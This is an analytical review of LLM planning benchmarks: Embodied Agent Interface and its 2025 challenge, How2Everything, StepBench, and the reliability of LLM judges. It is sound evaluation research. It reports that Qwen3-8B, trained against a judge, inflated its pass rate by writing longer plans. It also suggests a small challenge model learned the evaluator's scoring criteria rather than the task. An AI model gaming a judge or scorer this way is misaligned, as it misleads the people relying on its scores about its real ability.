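*Embodied Agent Interface*, the household benchmark from Li and colleagues, includes a program that checks subgoals by running them in a simulator. The benchmark therefore needs no reference decomposition. For example, a plan to wash clothes can succeed whether it uses the washing machine or has them washed by hand.

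### What the model receives and writes

The benchmark divides household planning into four abilities and tests each one separately, using existing data or ordinary software for the others. Goal interpretation turns a person's instruction into a formal goal. Subgoal decomposition turns that goal into a series of intermediate states, while action sequencing turns it directly into actions. Transition modelling means writing the preconditions and effects of actions in PDDL.

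For subgoal decomposition, the model receives the formal goal and a description of the starting state. In one task, three pieces of plywood are on the living room floor, and the goal is that every piece of plywood is on the kitchen floor. The model has to write the states in between, in order.

It writes them in a small part of linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. Ordinary logic can describe a single moment, such as "the rag is wet and the fridge is open". Temporal logic can also express that the rag is wet first and the fridge is open later. Li and colleagues keep the usual words for combining statements, such as "and", "or", "not" and "for all", and add one word for time, "then". Its meaning is precise:

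```
"P then Q" is true of a run if there is a step k such that
    P is true at some moment up to step k, and
    Q is true at some moment after step k
```

P doesn't have to remain true, which suits subgoals that a later step undoes.

The paper's example is a plan for browsing the internet:

```
ontop(character, chair)
then holds_rh(character, mouse) and holds_lh(character, keyboard)
then facing(character, computer)
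```

The character is on the chair, then holds the mouse in its right hand and the keyboard in its left, then faces the computer. It must hold both objects at once but can pick them up in either order. The notation can therefore leave some of the order unspecified, as a dependency graph does.

### Turning subgoals into actions

Li and colleagues find the actions with a breadth-first search. It tries every action on its own, then every sequence of two, and so on, so the first solution it finds is one of the shortest. The search starts from the initial state and stops when the first subgoal is true. It then starts again from that state and searches for a way to reach the second subgoal.

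Their example for cleaning a fridge has six subgoals, which become seven actions:

| Subgoal | Actions |
|---|---|
| The rag is next to the sink | Grasp the rag, place it next to the sink |
| The sink is on | Turn on the sink |
| The rag is soaked | Soak the rag |
| The sink is off | Turn off the sink |
| The fridge is open | Open the fridge |
| The fridge is not stained | Clean the fridge |

This listing seems to be simplified. Under the action rules in the paper's prompt, a robot lets go of an object when placing it, can soak a rag only in a running sink, and needs a cleaning tool to clean a fridge. In a complete plan, the robot would put the rag in the sink and pick it up again before cleaning the fridge. Models often left out such steps.

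The Embodied Agent Interface documentation, *Subgoal Decomposition*, describes a narrower search than the paper does. Hand-written rules give one or more short lists of actions for each kind of subgoal. For "clean" in VirtualHome, one of the two simulators, the lists are "find the object and wipe it" and "find the object and wash it". In BEHAVIOR, the other simulator, the rule for putting one object on top of another adds an action to pick up the first object if the robot isn't already holding it. The search then tries combinations of these lists, skipping some to save time.

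The documentation includes a plan for the plywood task by o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. For each of the three pieces, the model listed three subgoals: the robot is holding the wood, the robot is in the kitchen, and the wood is on the kitchen floor and no longer in the robot's hand. Between pieces, it added a subgoal that the robot is back in the living room. That makes 11 subgoals, but the program needed only six actions, a grasp and a placement for each piece. The five subgoals about the robot's location required no action because BEHAVIOR has no command for walking.

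A difference in level of detail therefore does not lower a plan's score in this case. A plan without the five location subgoals should lead to the same six actions. One-to-one matching would give the shorter plan an F1 of at most 2 × 6 / 17 = 0.71 against the longer one.

### What counts as success

One subgoal plan can produce several action sequences, and the simulator tries them. The plan is executable if at least one sequence runs to the end, and it achieves the goal if at least one of those completed sequences also satisfies the final goal. If every sequence fails, the evaluator takes its error statistics from the one with the fewest errors.

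Another plywood task shows why the two measures differ. The goal included having board 78 next to board 79. The model planned to put board 78 next to board 79, then put board 79 next to board 80. The plan was executable, and each subgoal became true in turn, but moving board 79 separated it from board 78, so the goal was not met at the end.

The benchmark also gives partial credit when only some of a goal's conditions are met, but it treats a condition about "all" objects as one unit. If only two of three pieces of wood reach the kitchen, the condition that all the wood is there fails.

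When an action causes a problem, a checker assigns it to one of four types:

| Error | What the checker finds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Affordance | The object doesn't allow the action | Opening a shelf |
| Additional step | The effect of the action is already true | Switching on a light that is on |
| Missing step | A precondition is false and has never been true | Letting go of a book that the agent never picked up |
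| Wrong order | A precondition is false now but was true earlier | Letting go of a book that the agent has already put down |

The checker goes through the types in that order. Li and colleagues use a separate category, grammar errors, for plans that the program can't read, objects or actions that don't exist in the simulator, and actions given the wrong number of objects. For example, GPT-4o's plan for making coffee used a "pour" action, which the subgoal test doesn't have.

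The distinction between a missing step and the wrong order is partly arbitrary. In one plan, the robot picked up some soap, put it down and then tried to clean a cabinet. The checker labeled this "wrong order" because the robot had held the soap earlier. Picking it up again would also have fixed the plan, so "missing step" would have been an equally good label. The labels reliably show where a run went wrong, but they are less reliable evidence of what the model misunderstood.

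### How 18 models did in 2024

Li and colleagues tested 18 models on 338 instructions in VirtualHome and 100 tasks in BEHAVIOR. The VirtualHome instructions cover only 26 kinds of task, such as watching television, so many of them are similar. The reference solutions average 8.76 actions in VirtualHome and 14.6 in BEHAVIOR.

These are the goal success rates from the paper's overview table, in percentages, for writing subgoals and for writing actions directly. The last row gives the averages calculated from all 18 models:

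| Model | VirtualHome, subgoals | VirtualHome, actions | BEHAVIOR, subgoals | BEHAVIOR, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89.4 | 65.2 | 60.0 | 81.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.1 | 76.1 | 39.0 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4o | 87.6 | 71.5 | 49.0 | 47.0 |
| Mistral Large | 84.3 | 78.4 | 31.0 | 33.0 |
| o1-mini | 79.3 | 71.5 | 31.0 | 56.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4 | 59.0 | 21.0 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.8 | 21.3 | 22.0 | 10.0 |
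| Average of all 18 | 79.8 | 58.9 | 32.3 | 37.7 |

The paper lists o1-preview's result for subgoals on BEHAVIOR as 60.0% in the overview but 57.0% in the detailed tables. The documentation also lists 57.0%, so that figure is more likely to be right.

The difference is only three tasks and has little effect. The paper gives no error bars because repeated runs would have cost too much, but with 100 tasks, chance alone could move a score near 60% by about ten points in either direction. o1-preview's lead over GPT-4o on BEHAVIOR subgoals could therefore be luck, but its lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably isn't.

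The models made different errors in the two simulators. These are the percentages of subgoal plans with each kind of error:

| Model | BEHAVIOR, missing step | BEHAVIOR, additional step | VirtualHome, missing step | VirtualHome, additional step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 25.0 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o | 36.0 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 15.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44.0 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 24.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.0 | 2.0 | 5.6 | 16.0 |

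In VirtualHome, some goal conditions were often true from the start, but the models' plans still included steps to achieve them. For example, one plan included a step to plug in a washing machine that was already plugged in.

These additional steps were the most common error in VirtualHome, but they seem to have lowered the scores very little. In the detailed results, the executable plans and the plans with other kinds of error already add up to about 100%, so a plan with an additional step can still count as executable.

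Missing steps were much more damaging. Li and colleagues found that models often left out actions that seem trivial, such as opening a container before taking something out of it, even though the prompt included a warning about this.

BEHAVIOR also enforces more preconditions. Its robot needs a suitable tool before it can clean something, while VirtualHome lets the character wash an object without checking for one, so some plans that succeeded in VirtualHome would have failed in BEHAVIOR. Part of the gap between 89.4% and 60.0% comes from these stricter rules rather than from BEHAVIOR's longer tasks.

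### Are subgoals as hard to write as actions?

Li and colleagues conclude that decomposing a goal into subgoals is as complex as writing the actions, though elsewhere in the paper they claim only that it is not strictly easier.

The results support the weaker claim. In VirtualHome, all 18 models did better with subgoals, by an average of 21 points. In BEHAVIOR, 13 of the 18 did better with actions, four did better with subgoals and one scored the same on both. On average, the models did about five points better with actions there. o1-preview did 24 points better with subgoals in VirtualHome and 21 points better with actions in BEHAVIOR.

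The stronger claim is harder to assess because the two tests differ in more than what the model writes. A subgoal plan can produce several action sequences and succeeds if any one of them works, but a model that writes actions gets only one attempt. This should favour subgoals.

The BEHAVIOR prompts probably make actions easier to get right than subgoals. The action prompt states the main preconditions for most actions, including that an object must be in a running sink before the robot can soak it, and in a pan before the robot can cook it. The subgoal prompt gives some advice, such as how to remove a stain, but it defines "soaked" only as the object being soaked and doesn't mention that the simulator requires a running sink. This may be one reason why o1-preview's missing-step rate was 25% for subgoals but only 6% for actions.

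The subgoal prompt also called for a plan "as detailed as possible", so models described almost every change in the world, which is close to listing the actions in another form. The test doesn't show whether a short list of broad subgoals, such as a wet rag followed by a clean fridge, would be equally hard to write.

A small comparison with people suggests that the format is difficult. GPT-4o succeeded in 70% of subgoal tasks and people in 60%. On action tasks, people succeeded in 57.1% and GPT-4o in 42.9%. These figures are multiples of a tenth and a seventh, so there may have been only about ten subgoal tasks and seven action tasks, in which case GPT-4o led on subgoals by a single task. But people, who can presumably do household chores, failed a large share of the tasks, probably because they left out states that nobody would normally mention.

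A fairer comparison would give the model the same information about preconditions in both tests. It would also let a search repair both the action sequences and the subgoals, or neither.

### How much of the plan comes from the search

A powerful enough search could make the subgoals unnecessary. Suppose the rag is in a closed cabinet and the model's first subgoal is for the robot to be holding it. A search that tried every possible action would find that the robot can open the cabinet and then take the rag. Given enough time, it could find the whole plan from the final goal alone.

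The search time grows very quickly with the number of actions, however. If an agent has 30 possible actions at each step, there are 900 sequences of two actions and 729 million sequences of six. Two good subgoals could split a six-action plan into three searches of two actions each, or about 2,700 sequences in total. Li and colleagues say their search was manageable because the simulators had few actions and states, but that larger simulators might need shortcuts.

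The high rate of missing steps suggests that the search was much less thorough than the paper's description implies. If it had tried every action, it would have repaired many of these errors. The hand-written rules in the documentation fit the results better. In one failed BEHAVIOR plan, a subgoal was to have an onion on the countertop, but the onion was in a closed container. The rule for placing an object can add a missing grasp, but apparently nothing added a step to open the container.

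The scores therefore depend partly on which omissions the rules can repair. A model can omit the step of picking something up without losing marks, but omitting the step of opening a door can make the plan fail. Different rules might have changed the ranking of the models.

In some tasks the program's rules may supply nearly all the actions. Each of the three pieces of plywood has to be on the kitchen floor, and the rule for that state adds a grasp and a placement. If a model had only copied out the goal for each piece, the program would have produced the same six actions as it did from o1-preview's 11 subgoals.

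Copying the goal would make a useful baseline, like repeating the name of the task in TaskLAMA. If the search can solve a task from the goal alone, a model's success on that task is weak evidence that it can decompose instructions. An evaluator could leave those tasks out, or report how many actions the search had to add to each plan.

### Starting from an ordinary instruction

A person who says "serve a meal" doesn't provide a formal goal, so a good subgoal score doesn't show whether the model would have understood the request. A separate test, goal interpretation, compares the model's formal goal with the correct one.

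The correct goal for serving a meal includes the chicken being on a plate and the plate being on a table. Every model's goal instead had the chicken directly on the table. People do talk about putting the chicken on the table, but a robot that took this literally would not use a plate.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best F1 for goal interpretation in BEHAVIOR, at 82.7%. The best in VirtualHome was only 42.7%, from o1-preview, which included 65.4% of the correct conditions, but only 31.8% of the conditions it wrote were correct. Models often added intermediate states to the final goal, such as the open freezer in the drinking task.

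To see how these errors affect planning, Li and colleagues had some of the models interpret BEHAVIOR's instructions first and then write subgoals for their own version of the goal. These are the results, in percentages:

| Model | Goal success, correct goal supplied | Goal success, own goal | Executable, correct goal supplied | Executable, own goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.0 | 38.0 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
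| Claude 3 Opus | 39.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 37.0 | 37.0 | 47.0 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.0 | 3.0 | 29.0 | 14.0 |

GPT-4o's plans were almost as likely to run as before, but more of them achieved the wrong thing, and goal success fell by ten points. The effect might be larger in VirtualHome, where models were worse at interpreting goals, but this experiment covered only BEHAVIOR.

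The model also normally receives a correct list of the objects and their states, which a real robot has to get from its cameras. In another BEHAVIOR test, Li and colleagues replaced the correct list with one that a vision model had produced from images. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the vision model, 8% of the listed states and relations were wrong and the subgoal plans succeeded in 75% of tasks. With a LLaVA model, 83% were wrong and success fell to 12.5%. The success rates are all multiples of 12.5%, so there may have been only eight tasks. Still, a planner is unlikely to do well when most of its information about the room is false.

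### The 2025 challenge

A competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, produced much higher scores on BEHAVIOR. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurIPS 2025 Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents Challenge*, report that 58 teams took part and made more than 4,500 submissions. The teams could practise on the original tasks, and the organisers built a hidden test set for the final round. These are the subgoal results for the three winners, the team that received an award for innovation, and Gemini 2.5 Pro without any special preparation:

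| System | VirtualHome, executable | VirtualHome, goal success | BEHAVIOR, executable | BEHAVIOR, goal success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxisTilted2 (first) | 91.2 | 78.7 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| SingaX (second) | 89.1 | 79.3 | 86.0 | 79.0 |
| CtrlAct (third) | 89.9 | 73.3 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| nju-lamda12 (innovation) | 86.6 | 74.7 | 88.0 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.3 | 71.3 | 65.0 | 59.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well on BEHAVIOR as o1-preview did in 2024. Most of its failed plans there couldn't run. In VirtualHome, 17% of its plans ran to the end without achieving the goal, and 11.7% didn't run at all.

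The results also cast more doubt on the idea that subgoals are easier than actions in VirtualHome, since goal success for the two differed by less than four points for all five systems. The 21-point advantage for subgoals in 2024 may have come from the particular tasks or how the evaluator handled them, rather than from anything general about writing subgoals.

The teams mostly improved their scores by giving models more information about the simulator or more chances to correct mistakes. SingaX used GPT-5 to turn the error logs from practice runs into general rules, such as opening anything closed before interacting with it. It added these rules to the prompts of three families of models, then used another model to choose the best answer. The nju-lamda12 team gave its model a checklist for subgoals, covering whether a container was open, a tool was switched on and the right instrument was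 available. Its agent could also simulate a plan, look at the errors and try again.

Bao and colleagues conclude that leading models have enough general knowledge, and they attribute many failures to a mismatch between how people talk and what a simulator requires. For example, someone who asks for the milk to be put in the fridge doesn't mention walking there, opening the door or having a free hand. The effect of the rules and checklists supports this explanation. However, the teams changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the table how much each change helped.

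AxisTilted2 trained its own models instead. A larger model wrote plans and revised them up to eight times, using the errors listed by the benchmark's evaluator. The team then trained small models on the corrected answers. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters scored almost perfectly on BEHAVIOR. A model that small is unlikely to understand household work broadly. It probably learned the simulator's rules and the evaluator's scoring criteria very well, which is useful for a robot in that simulator but may not help in a different kitchen.

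The test tasks may also not have been entirely new. The final test set had 4,745 instructions, but every reported BEHAVIOR success rate is a whole-number percentage, as one would expect from a set of exactly 100 tasks, which is the size of the public BEHAVIOR set. If the final round reused those public tasks, AxisTilted2's 97% would partly reflect practice on the same problems.

The description of the test set is also inconsistent. It lists 11,840 steps in total, about 2.5 per instruction, but gives the average as 8.76. A test of two- or three-step tasks would be much easier than one of nine-step tasks, so the inconsistency makes the scores harder to compare with those from 2024.

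The organisers announced another round for the CVPR computer vision conference in 2026. EAI Challenge's *Embodied Agent Interface Challenge @ CVPR 2026* lists the same four abilities, and the leaderboard has a separate column for subgoal decomposition, which was empty before the competition opened. The rules let teams use outside models and data if they disclose them, but forbid labelling the test data by hand. These rules make cheating harder, but a team can still train a model on one simulator's requirements. Testing the same model in a simulator it wasn't trained on, with different objects and preconditions, would show how much of its skill carries over.

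## Testing everyday plans that cannot be run

A simulator can test a plan for cleaning a fridge, but nobody has built one for selling a share of an apartment or turning ordinary flour into cake flour. Requests like these are common. *How2Everything* cites an estimate that how-to advice makes up about 8.5% of ChatGPT conversations.

When evaluators cannot run a plan, they have two alternatives. They can have a language model read the plan and look for a critical failure, or they can take existing procedures and ask the model under test questions with known answers, such as which step is missing.

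### Looking for critical failures

In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues extracted 351,000 procedures from web pages on 14 topics and set aside 7,000 as a test called How2Bench. They left out tasks that are hard to judge from the written steps alone, such as ones that depend on a particular app's menus. The model under test receives a goal, a list of the things the reference plan uses, and the number of steps to write. Providing these details makes plans easier to compare, but a real user wouldn't supply most of that information.

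A second model, the judge, then compares the plan with the reference and checks for missing actions, harmful additions, contradictions, and instructions too vague to follow. A plan fails if any of these flaws is bad enough to keep the plan from achieving its goal or make the instructions unusable. The tested model's score is the share of its plans that pass.

For example, one task was to sell a share of a jointly owned apartment. In the reference plan, the seller notifies the co-owners through a notary, waits 30 days in case they want to buy the share, and then sells it. A model's plan included the notice but skipped the wait. That is a critical failure because the law requires the waiting period. In a task about making a terracotta pot as a gift, writing a different message on the pot would not be critical.

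Rahmani and colleagues use the same definition for StepBench, their collection of wikiHow procedures, but give the model only the title of the task. Llama 3.1 8B's plan for making cake flour from all-purpose flour was to measure a cup of flour, sift it several times and store it in an airtight container. The reference also replaces two tablespoons of the flour with cornstarch. The judge failed the plan because, without the cornstarch, the result is still all-purpose flour. Matching the steps one by one would have given the plan credit for measuring and sifting.

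The judge can also accept a plan that differs from the reference. To find out how long a Linux computer has been running, the reference used `uptime -p` and Llama's plan used `uptime`. The plan's output looks different but contains the answer, so the judge accepted it.

Still, the judge depends heavily on the reference. Its prompt says the reference is guaranteed to work and tells it to rely as little as possible on outside knowledge. One example in the prompt treats soaking red lentils for 30 minutes instead of eight hours as a critical failure, although many cooks don't soak red lentils at all. A judge that follows this example will reject some good plans. It will also inherit any mistakes in the references, and StepBench's human checkers found quite a few.

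### How often the judge agrees with people

People find this hard too. In early trials by Chang and colleagues, some annotators called every difference from the reference critical, while others missed obvious failures in fluent plans. Agreement between annotators was 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.59 after better training and a qualification test. Agreement on which step failed first was only 0.31, so a judge's verdict on the whole plan is probably more reliable than its account of what went wrong.

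Both teams then compared GPT-5's verdicts on 200 plans with the majority verdicts of three people. They also trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate GPT-5's verdicts. This technique, called distillation, gives researchers a judge that is cheap to run and won't change when a company updates its models.

| Agreement on 200 plans | How2Everything | StepBench |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator with the others | 84.7–88.5% | 87.2–90.5% |
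| GPT-5 with the human majority | 83.0% | 85.5% |
| Distilled judge with the human majority | 80.5% | 82.5% |

GPT-5 agrees with people nearly as often as they agree with each other. But about half of the StepBench plans contained a failure, so tossing a coin would have produced 50% agreement. The How2Everything sample also excluded procedures that require specialised knowledge, so the judge may do worse on tasks such as electrical work.

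How closely judges agree with people also depends on which quality they are rating. *AdaPlanBench* (2026) had judges rate plans on eight qualities. The judges' average matched the human rating exactly in at least 60% of cases for six of the qualities, but not for physical plausibility or effectiveness, which probably matter most to whether a plan would work.

Judges can look much better when they are tested on ranking whole systems. *RECIPE* (Seminara, Furnari and Torresani, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.900 between a judge's ranking of planning systems and people's ranking. Averaging over many plans cancels out some of the judge's mistakes, so this correlation doesn't mean the judge is right about 90% of individual plans.

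### What the judge's errors do to small differences

The final StepBench scores come from the distilled judge. It disagreed with the human majority on 17.5% of plans, but this doesn't mean that a model's score is off by 17.5 points, because some errors cancel out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the relationship:

```
judged pass rate = θ × a + (1 − θ) × b

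θ = the true share of valid plans
a = the share of valid plans that the judge accepts
b = the share of failed plans that the judge accepts by mistake
```

StepBench's judge accepts 84.8% of valid plans (a = 0.848) and 19.8% of invalid ones (b = 0.198). A model's expected score is therefore 58.8% if 60% of its plans are valid, and 65.3% if 70% are valid, so a real difference of ten points shrinks to 6.5.

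That assumes the judge makes the same errors with both models. If it doesn't, their scores can differ even when the models are equally good. Suppose two models each write valid plans 70% of the time, but one has a more polished style. The judge accepts 88% of its valid plans and 25% of its invalid ones, compared with 85% and 20% for the other model. Their scores would be 69.1% and 65.5%. Testing more plans wouldn't remove this gap of 3.6 points.

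Small differences in StepBench's results are therefore weak evidence. Qwen3 32B scored 73.8% without extended reasoning and 75.7% with it. With 6,885 procedures, that 1.9-point gap is probably too large to come from chance in which tasks were chosen, but the judge could easily have caused it. The gap between Llama 3.1 8B at 53.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.1% is much too large to attribute to the judge.

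GPT-5.6 Sol's score suggests that the judge's error rates vary between models. If the judge accepted only 84.8% of valid plans from every model, no model could score above 84.8%, but GPT-5.6 Sol did. The 84.8% estimate comes from about 100 valid plans, so it may be several points too low. But the judge probably also accepts GPT-5.6 Sol's valid plans more often than other models', perhaps because they are clearer.

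Lee and colleagues propose correcting for the judge's errors by solving the formula for θ. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this gives 111%, which is impossible. A useful correction would require people to label a sample of that model's own plans.

With those labels, an evaluator might not need the judge. The formulas in the same paper imply that if a judge is equally accurate on good and bad plans, its results are worth correcting only if it is right more than about 85% of the time. Below that, people can estimate a model's pass rate more precisely by grading a random sample of its plans themselves. StepBench's distilled judge falls short of this threshold, and GPT-5 barely reaches it. A judge is still useful for comparing many models cheaply if the differences between them are large.

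### Longer plans get better scores

Length is one known source of error. Chang and colleagues found that rewriting a plan in more words could raise its score even when they tried not to add information. To reduce this bias, they fixed the number of steps and asked for one short sentence per step. Some bias remained, and plans that were ten percentage points longer relative to the reference had roughly 10–20% better odds of passing.

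The effect was much larger in models trained to score higher with the judge. Qwen3-8B reached 48.6% on How2Bench when trained with an extra reward for staying close to the reference's length. Without that reward, it reached 67.0%, almost the same as GPT-5's 68.0%, by writing plans about 50% longer than the references. Some of the extra words may have been useful, since plans often fail because they leave out a time or temperature. But such a small model is unlikely to have become almost as good at planning as GPT-5.

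StepBench doesn't control the length of full plans, so some of the differences between its models may come from how much they wrote.

The choice of judge affects scores too. Before this training, the distilled judge passed 38.5% of Qwen3-8B's plans, GPT-5 passed 32.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 20.1%. But when four judges scored plans from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, they ranked the models in the same order. A pass rate is therefore more useful for ranking models on one test than for estimating how many plans would work.

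Pass rates are also hard to compare across tests. Qwen3 32B scored 46.0% on How2Bench and 73.8% on StepBench. How2Bench's procedures have 5 to 15 steps, while StepBench's have a median of four. On How2Bench, each additional step cut the odds of passing by about a fifth.

### Questions with known answers

Rahmani and colleagues also made five diagnostic tasks from each StepBench procedure. The tea plan shows how they work:

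| Task | What the model receives | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Last step | Boil water, add the bag, pour, wait, and four possible endings | Choose "remove the bag" |
| Missing step | The plan with a gap after adding the bag, and four possible steps | Choose "pour the water into the cup" |
| Incorrect step | The plan with one step replaced by a step from a different procedure | Find the replacement |
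| Reordering | The five steps, shuffled | Restore the original order |
| Next step | Boil water, add the bag | Write the next step |

A program can score the first four tasks without a judge. For the last task, Rahmani and colleagues insert the model's step into the reference plan and have the distilled judge check the resulting plan.

The wrong options come from other procedures. One is as similar as possible to the correct step, one comes from a different task in the same category, and one comes from a different category. These options make the questions harder to answer from the topic alone, but a wrong option can also be a reasonable answer. If the missing step is "wait", for example, "let it steep for five minutes" from a recipe for iced tea would work just as well.

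The team tested 14 configurations of 12 models, two of which had two settings each. Some of the results are below, in percentages. The first column of figures is plan validity, the share of complete plans in which the judge found no critical failure.

| Model | Plan validity | Last step | Missing step | Incorrect step | Exact order | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.1 | 75.7 | 73.6 | 66.5 | 63.0 | 79.7 |
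| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 78.8 | 78.2 | 71.1 | 58.7 | 77.0 |
| Command A Reasoning | 82.0 | 67.9 | 43.9 | 60.5 | 51.8 | 70.0 |
| Command A | 67.4 | 65.5 | 59.1 | 61.2 | 44.3 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 66.2 | 53.9 | 24.9 | 56.9 | 45.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 57.3 | 42.4 | 28.2 | 49.9 | 35.2 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 11.2 | 25.4 | 28.2 | 49.7 | 38.0 | 64.1 |
| Random choice | – | 25.0 | 25.0 | – | – | – |

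GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the best plans, but Gemini 3 Flash was better at choosing missing steps and spotting incorrect ones. Command A and Qwen3 14B scored almost the same on plan validity, yet Command A was far better at finding a missing step. Rahmani and colleagues see this as a difference in ability that scores for whole plans would not show.

Some of the low scores on missing steps may come from models misunderstanding the question. The prompt asks for a "step index", which a model could take to mean the position of the gap instead of the number of the option. Qwen3 14B did no better than chance on missing steps, although it found incorrect steps 56.9% of the time and usually wrote valid plans. Command A Reasoning also did much worse on missing steps than Command A, despite writing better plans. Looking at the wrong answers would show whether the models misunderstood the procedures or the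 question.

Formatting also affected the reordering scores. The software couldn't read 440 of Gemini 3 Flash's answers and marked them all wrong. About 62.7% of the answers it could read were correct, very close to GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score.

### Why a model can plan well and fail at reordering

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote valid plans 92.1% of the time but restored the exact order of only 63.0% of procedures, even though it already had the right steps. Much of this gap probably comes from the stricter standard for reordering, which accepts only the original order, while the judge of the written plans accepts a different order if it doesn't change the outcome.

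In the tea plan, boiling the water and adding the bag can come in either order. A model that has learned every constraint and picks between the two valid orders at random will match the reference only half the time. With two such pairs there are four valid orders, and it will match only a quarter of the time. A model can do better by guessing which order people usually write down, but this reflects knowledge of writing habits rather than of what the task requires.

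Interchangeable steps seem to be common. Anika and Miah (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Reasoning Over Ordered Procedural Steps*, wanted recipes in which every step had to follow the one before it. They had a Llama 3 model check 5,000 recipes twice, and only 1,740 passed both times. The filter was unreliable. For example, its reason for accepting one quinoa recipe mentions soymilk and a blender, which aren't in the recipe. But even if many more recipes were strictly ordered than the filter found, many others would have more than one valid order.

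Models still make real ordering errors. On the recipes that passed, the best of five small models put 71% of the steps in exactly the right position. This measure can also exaggerate small mistakes, because moving the first of six steps to the end puts all six in the wrong position but leaves ten of the 15 pairs in the right order. The same model ordered about 96% of pairs correctly, but it often made at least one mistake in a full recipe.

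StepBench's results by length are consistent with this. GPT-5.6 Sol restored the order of 86.8% of two-step procedures but only 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. Longer procedures have more chances for a mistake, since a nine-step procedure has eight pairs of neighbouring steps and a two-step procedure has only one. If the model had an independent 86.8% chance of getting each pair right, it would get all eight right 32% of the time. This rough calculation suggests that each decision about order may be no harder in a long procedure than in a short one.

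Partial credit supports this. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell only from 86.8 on the shortest procedures to 76.6 on the longest, where 100 means the exact order and lower scores mean more changes are needed. It took the test with extended reasoning switched off, so it may be able to score higher than 63.0%.

An evaluator could separate harmless changes in step order from real errors by scoring the answers against a dependency graph, as WorFBench does when it allows several orders. It would take less effort to have people examine a few hundred of the GPT-5.6 Sol orders marked wrong and count how many would still work.

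### What a correlation of 0.96 can show

Ranking the 14 configurations by exact order gave almost the same result as ranking them by plan validity, with a correlation of 0.96. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the diagnostic tasks could therefore indicate plan quality with fewer resources, since reordering doesn't need a judge.

This works for a rough ranking, but it doesn't show that ordering is what makes a plan good. The other four tasks also correlated strongly with plan validity, from 0.85 for missing steps to 0.95 for last steps. With only one configuration per model, choosing the last step correlated more strongly than reordering, at 0.96 against 0.94.

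A likely reason is that stronger models tend to do better on almost everything. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a general factor behind their scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that a single number for a model's overall ability predicts its benchmark scores well, although some models have particular strengths and weaknesses. StepBench's models range from Qwen3 4B to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a mathematics test might have ranked them in nearly the same order.

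The sample is also less varied than it looks. Six of the 14 configurations are Qwen3 models, which have similar designs and training.

Ranking models by their reordering scores can also hide large differences in how well they plan. Qwen3 4B scored slightly higher on reordering than its Instruct version (38.0% against 35.2%), but only 11.2% of its plans were valid, compared with 57.3% of the Instruct version's.

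Comparing results on individual procedures would be a better test. If ordering skill matters for planning, a model should write valid plans more often for procedures whose steps it can put in order, even after accounting for length and difficulty. Rahmani and colleagues warn that their correlation holds across models and doesn't predict whether a particular plan will be valid.

### Lower scores on procedures from 2026

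Models did worse on the 214 procedures from wikiHow articles published in 2026. After adjusting for category and length, Rahmani and colleagues found these average changes, in percentage points:

| Last step | Missing step | Incorrect step | Exact order | Next step | Plan validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.4 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −8.3 | −7.5 | −16.2 |

They argue that the small changes in the first three tasks and the models' similar rankings on both sets suggest that memorisation had only a limited influence. They say the larger declines don't prove memorisation, because differences between the two sets may have contributed to them.

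The argument is weaker for the tasks where scores fell. A model that has read an article should benefit most when it has to reproduce the article's steps or their order, and less when it only has to spot a step that doesn't belong. The rankings would also stay the same if memorisation had helped every model by a similar amount.

Vaguer titles could explain some of the drop in plan validity. The new titles average 7.1 words, compared with 10.6 in the main set, so they give the model less information about what the reference plan contains. But when Rahmani and colleagues adjusted for title length instead of procedure length, the drop grew to 19.7 points. This check is weak because only 73 procedures in the main set have titles of six words or fewer. Short titles are also a poor explanation for the fall in reordering performance, because the model sees all the steps in that task.

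The results for individual models don't settle the question either. If larger models had memorised more, they should have lost more points. That happened on reordering, where Gemini 3 Flash lost about 20 points and Llama 3.1 8B lost almost none, though Llama had started at only 16%. But on plan validity, Llama lost more than GPT-5.6 Sol (22.1 points compared with 15.7).

A controlled experiment in *How2Everything* gives a better estimate of how much memorisation can help. The team continued training two models on a collection that contained certain web pages zero, one, three, six or ten times, then tested them on procedures from those pages. Compared with no exposure, the largest gain was 3.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 6.1 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Most of the gain came from seeing a page once, and ten exposures were no better. If StepBench's models benefited by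 a similar amount, memorisation would explain less than half of the 16.2-point drop. But the larger model gained almost twice as much, so the effect on the largest commercial models could be greater.

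## Testing decomposition across several levels

StepBench and most of the other tests score a single layer of steps. "Serve tea and toast" needs at least two layers, because making tea and making toast are separate tasks with steps of their own. To test a model on both layers, an evaluator needs to know exactly which steps belong to which task.

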